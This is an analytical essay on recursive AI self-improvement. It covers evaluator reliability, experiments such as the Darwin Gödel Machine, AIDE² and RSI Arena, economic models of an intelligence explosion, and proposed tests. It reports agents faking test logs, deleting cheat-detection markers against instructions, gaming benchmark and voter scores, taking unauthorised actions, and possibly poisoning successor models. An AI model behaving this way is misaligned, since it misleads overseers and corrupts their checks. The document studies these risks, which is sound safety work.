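Chen and colleagues rank evaluators by how trustworthy they are. Formal verifiers, such as programs that check every step of a mathematical proof, rank highest, and a model's unaided opinion of its own work ranks lowest. In the literature they survey, self-improvement works best with highly ranked evaluators, which fits Hassabis's view that coding and mathematics are easier to automate. The ranking doesn't help with choosing what to work on, since a proof checker can't show whether a theorem was worth proving.

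They also cite an influential finding that models mostly can't correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that trying can make their answers worse. In a study of literary translation with nine models, revision mainly improved fluency, style and terminology. It moved the text closer to what the reviser would have written anyway, rather than correcting the draft's errors. Almost every new system in the survey therefore bases its criticism on something external, such as the result of running the code.

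It also matters whether the system can change the evaluator. A fixed outside test lets researchers compare round 5 with round 1, but it may become too easy or leave out something important. An evaluator that the system can change can become more demanding as the system improves, but the system can also raise its score by making the evaluator more lenient.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Gödel machine is a hypothetical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are practically impossible for real AI systems, so the early self-improving system in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used a test instead. The system was a coding agent that edited its own harness, the code that gives a model its tools, instructions and working methods. The model inside, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stayed the same.

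The system ran for 80 rounds. In each round, it picked a version from an archive of earlier agents, had that version modify itself, and scored the result on programming tasks. The archive included versions that scored badly, because a change that looked useless sometimes led to a better one later. Among other changes, the agent gave itself more precise editing tools and learned to make several attempts at a task and choose the best.

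Its success rate rose from 20 to 50 percent on SWE-bench, a test of fixing problems in real software, and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. On the 50 Polyglot tasks that the loop used for scoring, it rose from 14 to 38 percent. The gain on the full Polyglot benchmark was therefore about a third smaller than on those 50 tasks, roughly as expected if some of the gain on them came from luck or from overfitting to them.

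Much of the improvement carried over to a newer model and a different benchmark. When Zhang and colleagues ran both harnesses with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original solved 19 percent of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5 percent. The agent evolved on SWE-bench also scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot, about twice the original's score. Transfer was weaker in the other direction, and the agent evolved on Polyglot scored only 24.5 percent on SWE-bench.

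In a comparison run, the original agent did all the editing, and progress soon tapered off. This is good evidence that the improved agents were better at improving agents. One run took about two weeks, and Zhang and colleagues left longer runs for later, so it is unclear where the full system would have levelled off. The system couldn't change the model or the rules for choosing from the archive.

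The agent sometimes cheated. Sakana AI, the Japanese company that helped develop the system, reports in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that the agent wrote a fake log showing that its code had passed tests it had never run. It later read the log and treated it as real. The developers then scored the agent on whether it invented tool results and asked it to improve that score. In many cases it found real solutions. In others it removed the markers used to detect invented results, although the developers had told it not to, and one version that did this got a perfect score.

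The developers caught this because they had a record of every change to the code. They could read that record in 2025, when the changes were few and fairly simple, but it would be harder to review thousands of changes a day. Sakana AI has since reported problems in its own loops, including changes that pass benchmarks but fail in deployment, though it gives no figures.

### AIDE² and hidden scores

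Weco AI, which develops research agents, tried to keep the scoring out of its agent's reach. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's system, AIDE², which has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent works on tasks such as training a model, and can see one set of scores. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the research agent's harness and keeps the rewrite only if it does better on data hidden from the research agent. Each task has a fixed budget, so a rewrite can't win by using more resources.

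Over eight days, the outer loop proposed 99 rewrites and kept seven. The private grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 scored by an agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years. Two further runs kept two and four rewrites. The improvements also carried over to four benchmarks that were not used to select the rewrites.

| Benchmark | Starting agent | Agent from step 47 | Agent from step 85 | Weco's human-built agent |
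|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (optimisation contests) | 1,536 | 1,713 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning competitions) | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| FML-Bench (machine-learning research) | 15.0% | 19.7% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

Most of these gains had come by step 47, about halfway through the run. The loop accepted two more rewrites after that, but among the benchmarks outside its own scoring, only ALE-Bench shows a clear further improvement.

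The main run was also only loosely recursive, because Weco's human-built agent did all the rewriting, using a stronger model than the agent it was rewriting. Srikanth and colleagues tested recursion more directly by having the step-47 agent do the rewriting. They compared it with the human-built agent in three runs each, and the average grades ended at 0.780 and 0.782. The step-47 agent may have got there sooner, after about 20 steps instead of 40, but they call the result inconclusive. The loop had produced a better research agent, but the test didn't show that this agent was better at improving other agents. Both averages were close to the main run's 0.778, so the method may have been near its limit on these tasks.

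The improved agents also seem to have gamed their scores less. Srikanth and colleagues had agents speed up small pieces of code that run on AI chips, then put that code into real training programs to see whether it was still faster there. The starting agent gamed the test in about 21 of 38 cases (55 percent) and the final agent in about 12 (32 percent), compared with about 15 (39 percent) for the human-built agent. The difference of about three cases between the final agent and the human-built one could easily be chance.

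Scoring on private data may explain the fall, because a rewrite that taught the agent to exploit the visible score would tend to do badly on the private one. But the loop had also added a reminder to the agent's instructions that private data would determine its score. If the reminder caused the fall, the agent might behave worse when it thinks nobody will check.

The agent wasn't fully separated from the scoring. One task's private scoring program crashed whenever a single test case failed, and the final agent included a patch that stopped this. The patch was sensible, but it meant code written by the loop could affect how the loop was scored.

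### RSI Arena and the problem of several scores

The Darwin Gödel Machine and AIDE² changed only the harness. In *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ten agents each trained a separate, smaller model, but the agents themselves did not change. In the first round, the agents trained their models for six days, and people then compared the models' answers without knowing which model had written them. In the second, each agent received the votes on its own model and had three more days to improve it.

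The best model had closed 76 percent of the gap to the reference assistant (NVIDIA's own version) after the first round and 87 percent after the second, but the typical gain on the benchmarks was only two points. People's ratings improved more, with eight of the ten models moving closer to NVIDIA's assistant. Across the ten models, however, there was no clear relation between the change in people's ratings and the change in benchmark scores.

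Some agents had noticed what voters like. In the first round, the longer answer won 72 percent of the decisive votes, and one agent concluded that length was "the only lever". The typical answer from the model that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash trained grew from 61 tokens to 508. The model's rating rose by 172 points relative to NVIDIA's assistant, even after a statistical correction for length and formatting, while its benchmark result rose by four points. Some of the rating gain may be real improvement rather than gaming, because a 61-token answer may well have been too short to be useful, but the votes alone can't show how much.

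The model trained by MiniMax M3.1 Flash is a clearer warning. It gained 68 points with voters but lost 18 on the benchmarks, largely because its answers no longer ended in a format the scoring programs could read. It also gave more useful help with harmful requests, scoring 24.5 on a test of this, up from 2.6. The instructions had not mentioned safety. A loop that used only the votes would have accepted the new version as an improvement.

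The agents' own tests were also often unreliable. They ranged in size from 8 prompts to 1,400 questions. Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote a test that was too easy and relied on the result. It stopped work after 12 of the 144 hours in the first round, when its model had answered 59 of the test's 60 questions correctly, but that model had closed only 41 percent of the gap on the outside benchmarks.

Two rounds are too few to show where such a loop would level off. Huang and colleagues ran each agent only once, and the second round added both votes and training time, so they can't tell how much the votes helped.

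*RSI-Env* (Qu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gave a 27-billion-parameter model ten rounds of up to three hours each to improve its own harness and training. The improved system ran the next round, but it couldn't change the evaluation. In one run, the task was to get better at using knowledge. The model first changed its harness, and the new version then wrote 48 training examples and retrained the model. Accuracy on short factual questions rose from 82 to 85 and then 88 percent.

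During the same run, the system's accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 65.2 to 53.0 percent, although it had been instructed to preserve its other abilities. Its mathematics improved and its work with computer tools got worse. Outside tests measured these changes, but Qu and colleagues didn't use the results to decide which versions to keep. They accepted any version that loaded and ran properly. In a separate run, they gave the system access to its results on the factual test, but its accuracy still ended at 65.6 percent, well below where it had started, so good feedback is apparently not enough if the system can't use it well.

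### Checking at the frontier

Experienced evaluators can also struggle to score the strongest models. In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate ranged from 11 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the runs in which the model had cheated. Counting those runs as successes gives a higher estimate than counting them as failures. Neither method is quite right, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to do it honestly.

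The top of that range is more than 24 times the bottom, which is about a year and a half of progress if time horizons double every four months. METR could report both numbers and let readers interpret them, but in a self-improvement loop, the AI has to choose which version to keep.

In several tests in 2026, agents also took actions that nobody had authorised, so a good final score isn't enough to show that a run was acceptable. A person or an automated system also has to check how the model achieved that score.

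People can check the improvements, but they are slow. In a July study of 802 developers, He and colleagues (2026) found that human review was a bottleneck, as it is at Anthropic. By Amdahl's law, slow review limits how much the whole process can speed up, so a lab that wants to go faster has a strong reason to let models do more of the checking.

### Could a flaw pass from one model to the next?

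If models check their successors, a flaw in one generation could reach the next. Suppose a model is slightly biased towards answers that look thorough over answers that are right. It writes some of its successor's training examples, marks the successor's attempts at other tasks and designs the tests for release. The examples contain the bias, the marking rewards it, and the tests don't check for it because the model doesn't classify it as a fault. The successor may then learn a slightly stronger bias and do the same work for the next generation.

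All of this can happen without a model deceiving anyone. A model with its own goals could also deliberately tamper with its successor, and it would presumably try to avoid being caught. Chan and colleagues warn about this kind of "poisoning".

Whether the flaw grows depends on how much each round of training strengthens it and how much of it the checks remove, and a moderate difference in the checks can decide the outcome. Suppose the flaw affects 1 percent of answers and each round of training would double that share without checks. If the checks remove 40 percent of the flaw each time, the share grows by a fifth each generation and reaches about 6 percent after ten generations. If they remove 60 percent, the share shrinks by a fifth each generation and falls to about 0.1 percent.

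The evidence from real loops is mostly indirect. Zhang and colleagues warned that a loop could amplify misalignment over successive generations if its benchmarks left out properties such as safety, but they found no malicious behaviour in their own agents. The MiniMax-trained model in RSI Arena became less safe between rounds, which shows that an unmeasured property can get worse, but not that the agent passed on a flaw of its own. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *ReSI* that aligning one version of a model does not guarantee that later versions will stay aligned.

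The usual reply is that better models are also better checkers. A more capable reviewer should find more mistakes and design harder tests, and it can read far more of a successor's work than a person could. RSI Arena offers some support for this. Two agents found benchmark questions in their training data and removed them without being asked, and GPT-6 Astra twice retrained its model from scratch after doing so.

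*ReSI* is better evidence, because improving safety was its purpose. In each round, an automated system looks for ways to make a model behave unsafely, tries training methods to correct this, and selects the safest new version that still follows instructions and does not refuse too many harmless requests. Zheng and colleagues kept one kind of attack out of the training, and its average success rate across four models fell from 86 to 31 percent.

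The checks on a new version's other behaviour sensibly compare it with the original model instead of its immediate predecessor. If each version could lose 1 percent of its predecessor's ability and still pass, 20 rounds could remove almost a fifth of the original model's ability.

But *ReSI* used the same evaluation procedure in every round. People had decided what counted as unsafe, and the loop worked towards that standard. *ReSI* shows that AI can help make models safer when there is an outside test, which is a much weaker claim than saying AI can be trusted to set the test.

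Better checkers also help most with flaws they don't share with the model they are checking. A successor that learned from its predecessor's examples and marking will probably have some of the same blind spots, even if it is much better at finding ordinary bugs. It may also be better at recognising when somebody is testing it, as Astra was. If a model and its checker share a flaw, the checker will miss it, so a clean report from a closely related model is weak evidence that the flaw is absent. A lab would learn more from a checker trained by another company, or from people examining a sample of the work.

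## Would a closed loop keep speeding up?

If models could do all of AI research, including the checking, progress would probably jump at first, because a lab could run many more AI researchers than it could hire human ones. I. J. Good assumed that progress would then keep accelerating. But research usually gets harder as the easy discoveries run out, and some steps take time however clever the researcher is.

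### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law gives the overall speed-up when only part of a job gets faster. If a share p of the work goes s times faster, the whole job goes 1/(1 − p + p/s) times faster.

If AI did 95 percent of the work of building a model 100 times faster than people did, a job that used to take 100 days would take 5 days for the part AI can't speed up, plus 0.95 days for the rest. That is about 17 times faster. Infinitely fast AI would make the job only 20 times faster. Halving the slow part to 2.5 percent would help more, making the job about 29 times faster even if the AI got no faster.

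In a closed loop, the slowest step might be a training run or the wait for new chips, rather than a person. But the law describes only a single speed-up. Whether each generation of AI arrives sooner than the last depends on how research itself works.

### Returns to research

Let A be the level of a lab's software, so that when A doubles, the lab needs half as much computing power for the same result. Let R be its research effort. A standard model, adapted from one that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, then gives:

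growth rate of A = R^λ / A^β

The exponent λ (lambda) determines how much extra effort helps. If it is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles progress, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) determines how quickly ideas get harder to find. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, mentions two easy gains that AI research has already used up: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of training data.

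With human researchers, R grows only as fast as a lab can hire. In a closed loop, better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, so when A doubles, R doubles too. Putting A in place of R gives:

growth rate of A = A^(λ − β)

The growth rate now rises with A only if λ is larger than β, which means that the returns to research, r = λ/β, are above 1. Each doubling of A takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. The table shows three cases in which β = 1 and the first doubling takes a year.

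| | λ = 0.7 | λ = 1 | λ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling, relative to the last | 1.23 | 1 | 0.87 |
| Tenth doubling | 6.5 years | 1 year | 3.4 months |
| All ten doublings (about a 1,000-fold gain) | 30 years | 10 years | 5.8 years |

With an r of 1.2, progress accelerates, but only enough that ten doublings take about six years instead of ten. The sizes of the exponents matter as well as their ratio. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, r is still 1.2, but each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the last, so the acceleration is gentler.

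A loop with r below 1 eventually slows down, but it could produce large gains first. If closing the loop made research ten times faster overnight and λ were 0.7, as in the first column, the first doubling would take just over a month instead of a year. The lab would get through 12 doublings, a 4,000-fold gain, in just under five years. After that, each doubling would take more than a year. Evidence that r is below 1 therefore offers only limited reassurance to people who worry about the speed of AI progress.

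### Where the estimates of r come from

Estimating r is easier than estimating λ and β separately. If software has been improving at a steady rate, R^λ must have grown as fast as A^β, so r equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both are continuous rates (the natural logarithm of the yearly multiple).

Tadepalli, who works at the research organisation GovAI, applies this to recent data. Staff at the leading labs has multiplied by about 2.3 or 2.4 each year since ChatGPT appeared, a continuous growth rate of about 0.86. He pools four estimates and finds that AI has become about 2.5 times as efficient each year, a rate of 0.92. Dividing 0.92 by 0.86 gives an r of 1.07. Each doubling of cumulative research effort has therefore made AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the doubling needed to keep the pace from falling.

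He compares this with earlier estimates from Epoch AI and from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. For Epoch AI, Ege Erdil and colleagues studied computer chess, while Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill studied language models and computer vision. At Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson compared the rate of software improvement in several areas with the growth of research inputs, and Davidson and Thomas Houlden later made an estimate based on computer vision.

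| Estimate | Area | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues (2024) | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson (2025) | Several areas of software | None given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden (2025) | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill (2025) | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill (2025) | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
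| Tadepalli (2026) | Mainly the cost of running models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the central values are above 1, and the estimate for language models, the most relevant area, is the highest. But four of the six ranges extend well below 1. All the estimates may also credit researchers with some progress that came from having more chips to experiment with, because computing power grew enormously over the same years. A closed loop running on a fixed stock of chips wouldn't get that help, so its r could be lower than the historical one.

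### If experiments need chips

The simple model assumes that AI researchers are all a lab needs. In reality, they also need computing power to test their ideas. Economists often combine two inputs like this:

research output = [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

K is the compute available for experiments, L is the amount of research labour, human or AI, and a is the weight on compute. The exponent ρ (rho) measures how well compute and labour can replace each other. Enough labour can make up for a shortage of compute if ρ is positive, but not if ρ is negative. In the table, a is 0.5 and K stays at its present level of 1 while AI multiplies L.

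| Labour, compared with today | Output at ρ = −1 | Output at ρ = −0.2 | Output at ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 | 10 | 96 |
| 1 million times | 2.0 | 24 | 42,000 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 32 | Unlimited |

At ρ = −1, the formula is Amdahl's law again, with compute as the part that doesn't get faster. A lab with a million times the labour would only double its output. At ρ = −0.2, output could grow at most 32-fold. That would still transform the field, but the lab would need far more than a million times the labour to get close.

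A limit of either size eventually slows progress, even if r is above 1. Once extra researchers add almost nothing, R stops rising while ideas keep getting harder to find. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that with ρ below 0, software progress alone can cause an explosion only if ideas get easier to find as research advances. They consider this fairly implausible, because progress would then have exploded even with a constant number of human researchers.

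In the borderline case, ρ = 0, only labour's share of research counts, and the condition becomes (1 − a) × r > 1. If compute and labour matter equally, r has to be above 2, which is higher than any of the central estimates.

There are reasonable arguments on both sides about ρ. A better researcher can choose experiments more carefully, or learn from small ones what others learn from large ones. Jaffe and Sherburn found that Claude Opus 5.5 used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as human experts, which supports this argument, though the problems they used were small. Sceptics reply that somebody eventually has to test an idea at a large scale, and that thinking can't replace that test.

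Whitfill and Wu used data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to estimate how well compute can substitute for researchers. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period. If labs responded by buying much more compute per employee, compute and researchers are probably good substitutes. The elasticity of substitution, which equals 1/(1 − ρ) and is above 1 when ρ is positive, measures this response. They estimated it at 2.58, so a 1 percent rise in pay relative to the price of compute went with about 2.6 percent more compute per employee. At that elasticity, a shortage of compute wouldn't stop the loop.

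They then assumed that as frontier models grew, useful experiments had to grow too. When they counted the number of frontier-sized experiments a lab could run, instead of its raw compute, they estimated an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, researchers and experiments are needed in fixed proportions, so adding AI researchers without adding experiments achieves nothing.

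The same 27 observations support opposite conclusions, and the second estimate is particularly shaky. Whitfill and Wu had no history of how much compute each lab used for research, so they assumed that it was always a third of what the lab used for training. This implies that the number of frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that it could make the estimate badly wrong. The first estimate uses better data, but if it were correctly specified, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't have reversed its conclusion.

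### Acceleration before everything is automated

These models start from full automation, but a lab is more likely to automate its research gradually. Tadepalli allows for this by splitting software progress into capability (the share of research tasks that AI can do) and efficiency (how much AI gets done on those tasks with a given amount of compute).

Sustained acceleration requires improvements in both AI's efficiency and its capability. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that AI can't do limit the pace of progress. If only capability improves, the lab has to spread the same amount of AI labour over more tasks. But the loop can accelerate without ever closing completely, as long as the share of work left to people shrinks fast enough.

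Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons to estimate how fast the work left to people is shrinking. He assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. Under that assumption, and given how task lengths vary in METR's tests, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the remaining work. The estimated return for capability is 3.45, far above the 1 needed for acceleration, although the 95 percent interval runs from 0.60 to 8.22. The estimated return for efficiency is only 1.07, so efficiency is much more likely to be the obstacle to acceleration.

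The capability figure may be too optimistic because it assumes that AI's ability to automate real research grows as quickly as its ability to do METR's tasks. According to Naam, OpenAI's models reached 80 percent success without help only on research tasks that take a person about 15 minutes. Benchmark results would suggest that GPT-5.6 Sol could handle tasks of about four hours, 16 times as long. He acknowledges that the tasks differ. The calculation uses only the growth of the horizon, so the gap would matter if it were widening but not if it stayed constant.

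Tadepalli also ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published ranges. Both conditions held in 49 percent of them. He stresses that this isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion. His model covers only the compute that runs AI researchers, leaving out shortages of compute for experiments and training.

### Gain and delay

In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Mikhail Burtsev of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences adds a delay to the loop. An improvement in AI doesn't help research immediately, because a lab first has to test it, build it into a new model and put that model to work.

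His threshold is a ratio. It divides the gain in research productivity from a small improvement in AI by how much harder that improvement makes further progress. The gain counts only the part that survives the development process. Suppose an improvement could make later research 6 percent more productive, but half of that is lost because reviewers can't keep up or experiments fail, leaving 3 percent. If further progress gets 2 percent harder, the ratio is 3/2, or 1.5, and the effect grows from cycle to cycle. If progress gets 4 percent harder, the ratio is 0.75 and the effect fades.

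In Burtsev's basic model, more money or staff speeds everything up without changing the ratio. Rapid progress is therefore poor evidence that a lab has crossed the threshold. A lab that has only just crossed it might also look ordinary for a while.

The delay limits how fast an advantage can grow, however much research a lab does. The growth rate can't exceed the logarithm of the ratio, divided by the delay. With a six-month delay, the shortest possible doubling time is six months for a ratio of 2 and almost two years for a ratio of 1.2.

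In Burtsev's simulations, the timeline depends heavily on the strength of the feedback. Without feedback, human-level AI arrives after 24 years and superintelligence 72 years later. With the strongest feedback he tries, human-level AI arrives after four and a half years and superintelligence less than six months later. He chose the numbers to illustrate the range of possibilities, so they are not forecasts, but they do show that feedback shortens the second interval much more than the first, because it has had longer to compound.

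In all these simulations the ratio ends up below 1, because Burtsev assumes that any one approach to AI has a limited number of improvements left. A new approach could start another burst.

He also shows that labs can cross the threshold together when none has crossed it alone. If two labs each have a ratio of 0.8 from their own work, and each gains another 0.3 from the other's discoveries through published papers, shared tools or departing staff, their combined ratio is 1.1. A regulator who checked the labs one by one would find both below the threshold.

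### Is the feedback strong enough now?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to compare today's feedback with the threshold. It examines whether AI progress would keep accelerating if a lab added no people, chips or other outside inputs. This is a stricter test than whether the pace has doubled, as METR found at Anthropic while those inputs were growing.

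They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Across past models, doubling training compute has added about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling software efficiency adds as much. They also set r at 1, since both algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have roughly tripled each year. The loop then sustains itself if 4.5 more points of capability at least double a lab's research effort, which works out to about 15 percent more research per point.

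For the actual figure, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. In February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released, there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. If those 16 points account for the whole fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported for Claude Mythos Preview, productivity doubled every 8 points, or rose by about 9 percent per point. The feedback would therefore have to be about 1.8 times as strong to sustain itself.

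Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Making an engineer four times as productive also doesn't multiply a lab's research effort by four, because experiments need chips too. Both points suggest that the feedback is weaker than 9 percent per point. But 9 percent is an average over more than a year, and they think the effect of each additional point has been rising. Anthropic staff said in October that the company's newest internal model doubled productivity compared with Claude Mythos 5. If that is right, and the model scored less than 4.5 points higher, the feedback would already be strong enough for the loop to keep speeding up. The staff's answers are very weak evidence, but they illustrate how a lab could cross the threshold within a single generation of models.

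Naam estimates that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger, which is a much larger gap. Much of the difference between 1.8 and his range could come from how much one trusts staff's reports of their own gains. Technical workers in a METR survey, which Cunningham and colleagues also cite, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. With those gains in place of Anthropic's fourfold figure, the feedback would have to be 3.6 to 7.3 times as strong as it is.

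Naam expects AI to improve itself autonomously at some point. He doubts that this will lead to runaway superintelligence without a major conceptual breakthrough, but he says he could be wrong because forecasters have often underestimated AI. His estimate is a good reason not to assume that visible help from AI must be close to the threshold, but it describes the loop as it was in September. If the feedback doubled in strength each year, it would be five times as strong in a little over two years.

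The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also doubt that an explosion is likely. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* reports their findings that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last and that ideas are probably getting harder to find. This means that β is positive, which believers in an explosion can accept as long as λ is bigger than β.

Noahpinion contrasts this with an argument from Dwarkesh Patel, who thinks AI research resembles the kind of mathematics that AI suddenly became good at. In both, a tireless worker can make many easy advances that people never got round to. This is plausible, but the easy advances run out, which is why Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts". For example, if a program that runs on AI chips already uses half of their potential, no researcher can make it more than twice as fast. Progress may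 be fast on such tasks and then stall until AI gets better at the harder ones.

### Training time, chips and power

Some models of a closed loop predict infinite progress by a particular date, because each doubling takes less time than the last. The philosopher Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this requires the time for one trip around the loop to shrink towards zero. If it can't, progress can still be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite. For example, suppose every generation takes six months, but the first doubles capability, the second quadruples it, the third multiplies it by eight and the fourth by sixteen. After two years, capability is 1,024 times what it was.

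If software becomes ten times as efficient, a lab can train an equally good model in a tenth of the time or a better model in the original time, but it can't get the full gain in both speed and quality. Some improvements, such as better tools around an existing model, need no training run, so a lab can repeat the loop much faster with them.

A lack of training compute could also make better software useless. Cunningham and colleagues report evidence that many past improvements to algorithms worked mainly at large scale. In an extreme version they describe, capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of training compute and the software level. With 10 units of compute, raising the software level from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising it from 10 to 1,000 does nothing until the lab gets more compute. Real research is surely less extreme, but automated researchers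 could easily produce algorithms that their lab has too little compute to benefit from.

Amodei and Hassabis both named hardware as a limit, and AI may eventually ease that limit. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes three feedback loops, in software, chip technology and chip production. The two chip loops are much slower than the software loop. There is also an economic loop, in which better models earn more money to buy more chips.

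The world's stock of AI computing power grows about 3.3-fold a year, according to Cunningham and colleagues. If a lab's research compute grew that fast, the limits in the compute table would rise at the same rate. Fixed compute is therefore a fair assumption for an explosion that takes months, but too pessimistic for one that takes several years. The growth may not last, because it needs electricity, money and places to build. Local opposition helped to end at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

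Data could be another limit. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes how AI can generate its own training problems where it can check the answers. A closed loop might therefore accelerate in coding and mathematics while other abilities lag. This lag wouldn't stop the loop if AI research mostly needs coding and mathematics.

METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, compute or data that would halt Anthropic's progress over the next 12 months, Infobae reports. But METR wasn't confident of this, and its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the investigation. The material Anthropic redacted also included the analysis of bottlenecks, thezvi points out.

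### The number that matters most

In Tadepalli's simulations, whether an explosion occurs depends more on how fast AI becomes more efficient than on any other input. Knowing that rate exactly would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether one occurs, while knowing all the other inputs would remove 24 percent. An explosion never occurs in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but it occurs in 85 percent of the fastest fifth.

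Cunningham and colleagues list published estimates of this rate ranging from 1.5 times a year, for small-scale training, to 10 times a year, for all the software that goes into a model. Combined with Tadepalli's figure for the growth of research staff, the lowest estimate gives an r of about 0.5 and the highest gives about 2.7. A closed loop would slow down at 0.5 and speed up sharply at 2.7, if compute for experiments didn't run short.

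The choice of r also affects whether today's feedback could sustain the loop. Cunningham and colleagues find it too weak with r at 1, because doubling research effort adds about 4.5 points of capability and they estimate that it takes 8 points to double productivity. With Ho and Whitfill's r of 1.89 for language models, doubling research effort would add about 8.5 points, so the loop would already be just strong enough to sustain itself.

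But Tadepalli's ranking leaves out the compute bottleneck. If most efficiency progress came from having more chips for experiments, a high rate of progress is weak evidence that a closed loop would keep speeding up. The most important disputed number is therefore r with compute held fixed, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles and the lab gets no new chips. Researchers can't measure it from past progress because the leading labs have been adding researchers and chips at the same time.

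## What evidence would settle the question

A lab could measure r at fixed compute by deliberately keeping its own supply of chips constant. Two other experiments would test the more basic question of whether AI can do the research without people. Labs could try small versions of all three experiments with today's models.

### Taking people out of a research programme

The most direct test would compare a lab's research with and without human researchers. The lab would choose several areas of research, such as finding better training data, and set up two teams in each, one made up only of AI agents and the other of people working with the same agents. Both teams would start from the same model and get the same chips for six months. The AI team would choose its own problems, decide when to abandon an approach and judge which results to believe. People could stop it for safety reasons, but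 they would log each time they did.

Afterwards, the lab trains new models with each team's best work, and outside judges measure how much it helped without knowing which team produced it. It would be strong evidence that the loop can close if the AI teams did about as well as the human-staffed ones, and evidence against it if they fell behind, especially if the gap kept growing. Early results would mean little, because an AI team could spend weeks on problems that people had already identified. The agents that wrote the rejected NeurIPS papers had only six days, far too short to show whether they would have run out of good problems.

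Comparing one team that has human researchers with one that doesn't wouldn't settle much, since a single lucky discovery could decide the contest. If the two kinds of team were equally good, the teams with human researchers would win all five of five contests only about 3 percent of the time, so five pairs is roughly the minimum.

A university or an outside evaluator could run a small version. Each NeurIPS agent had $3,000 of model use for six days, and at that rate one agent would cost about $90,000 over six months. Twenty agents would cost $1.8 million per area, not counting chips or the other team's salaries. Only a frontier lab could run the full version, which needs unreleased models and enough compute for the results to matter. The main drawback for the lab would be giving a lot of that compute to a team that might waste it.

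The AI team could look better than it is if the lab picked research areas with clear scores, or if the staffed team's ideas reached it through a shared codebase. It could look worse than it is if the people on the staffed team worked unusually hard for six months because they knew they were competing with their replacements.

### A successor that builds a successor

In this test, a model builds its successor without human help, the successor builds another, and so on. Each model has to be better than the one that built it. RSI Arena doesn't meet this condition, because its agents trained separate, smaller models and stayed the same themselves.

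A new model can be better overall without being better at building AI. To test for that ability, the lab should give the original model and the newest one the same job at each generation, with the same materials and budget. If the newest model builds a better successor than the original does, the ability to improve AI has improved. Weco AI ran a comparison of this kind, but it involved only the software around a model and was inconclusive.

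The chain also has to be long enough to show whether the gains are shrinking. Suppose the first generation gains 10 points on some test. If every later generation also gains 10, the total after two generations is 20. If each gain is a fifth smaller than the last, the total is 18, and ordinary measurement error could hide the difference. After five generations, the totals are 50 and about 34, and the shrinking gains will never add up to more than 50, however long the chain runs.

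The result would favour closure if the fifth generation were still improving on tests that no model in the chain had seen, without losing other abilities. It would count against closure if the gains shrank towards zero, appeared only in the score the models were optimised for, or depended on a person fixing a failing run. A chain can also improve for several generations just by catching up with published methods, so the result would be much more convincing if the last model beat the best existing model of its size.

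An academic group could run a chain on an open model in weeks or months. But a model cheap enough for a university may be too weak to do research, and we couldn't infer much about stronger models from its failure. With frontier models, each generation could require a large training run. Anthropic completed three runs between July and October, so a lab could perhaps finish a chain within a year.

The frontier version is also the experiment most likely to go badly wrong, and it is roughly what Amodei wants Congress to prevent. Sarma and colleagues add that AI research agents already have insider-level access to a lab's code, data and models, and that an attacker who compromised one could subtly influence later systems. A lab would at least have to examine each model before letting it build the next. These checks needn't spoil the test, as long as the examiners don't help with the research.

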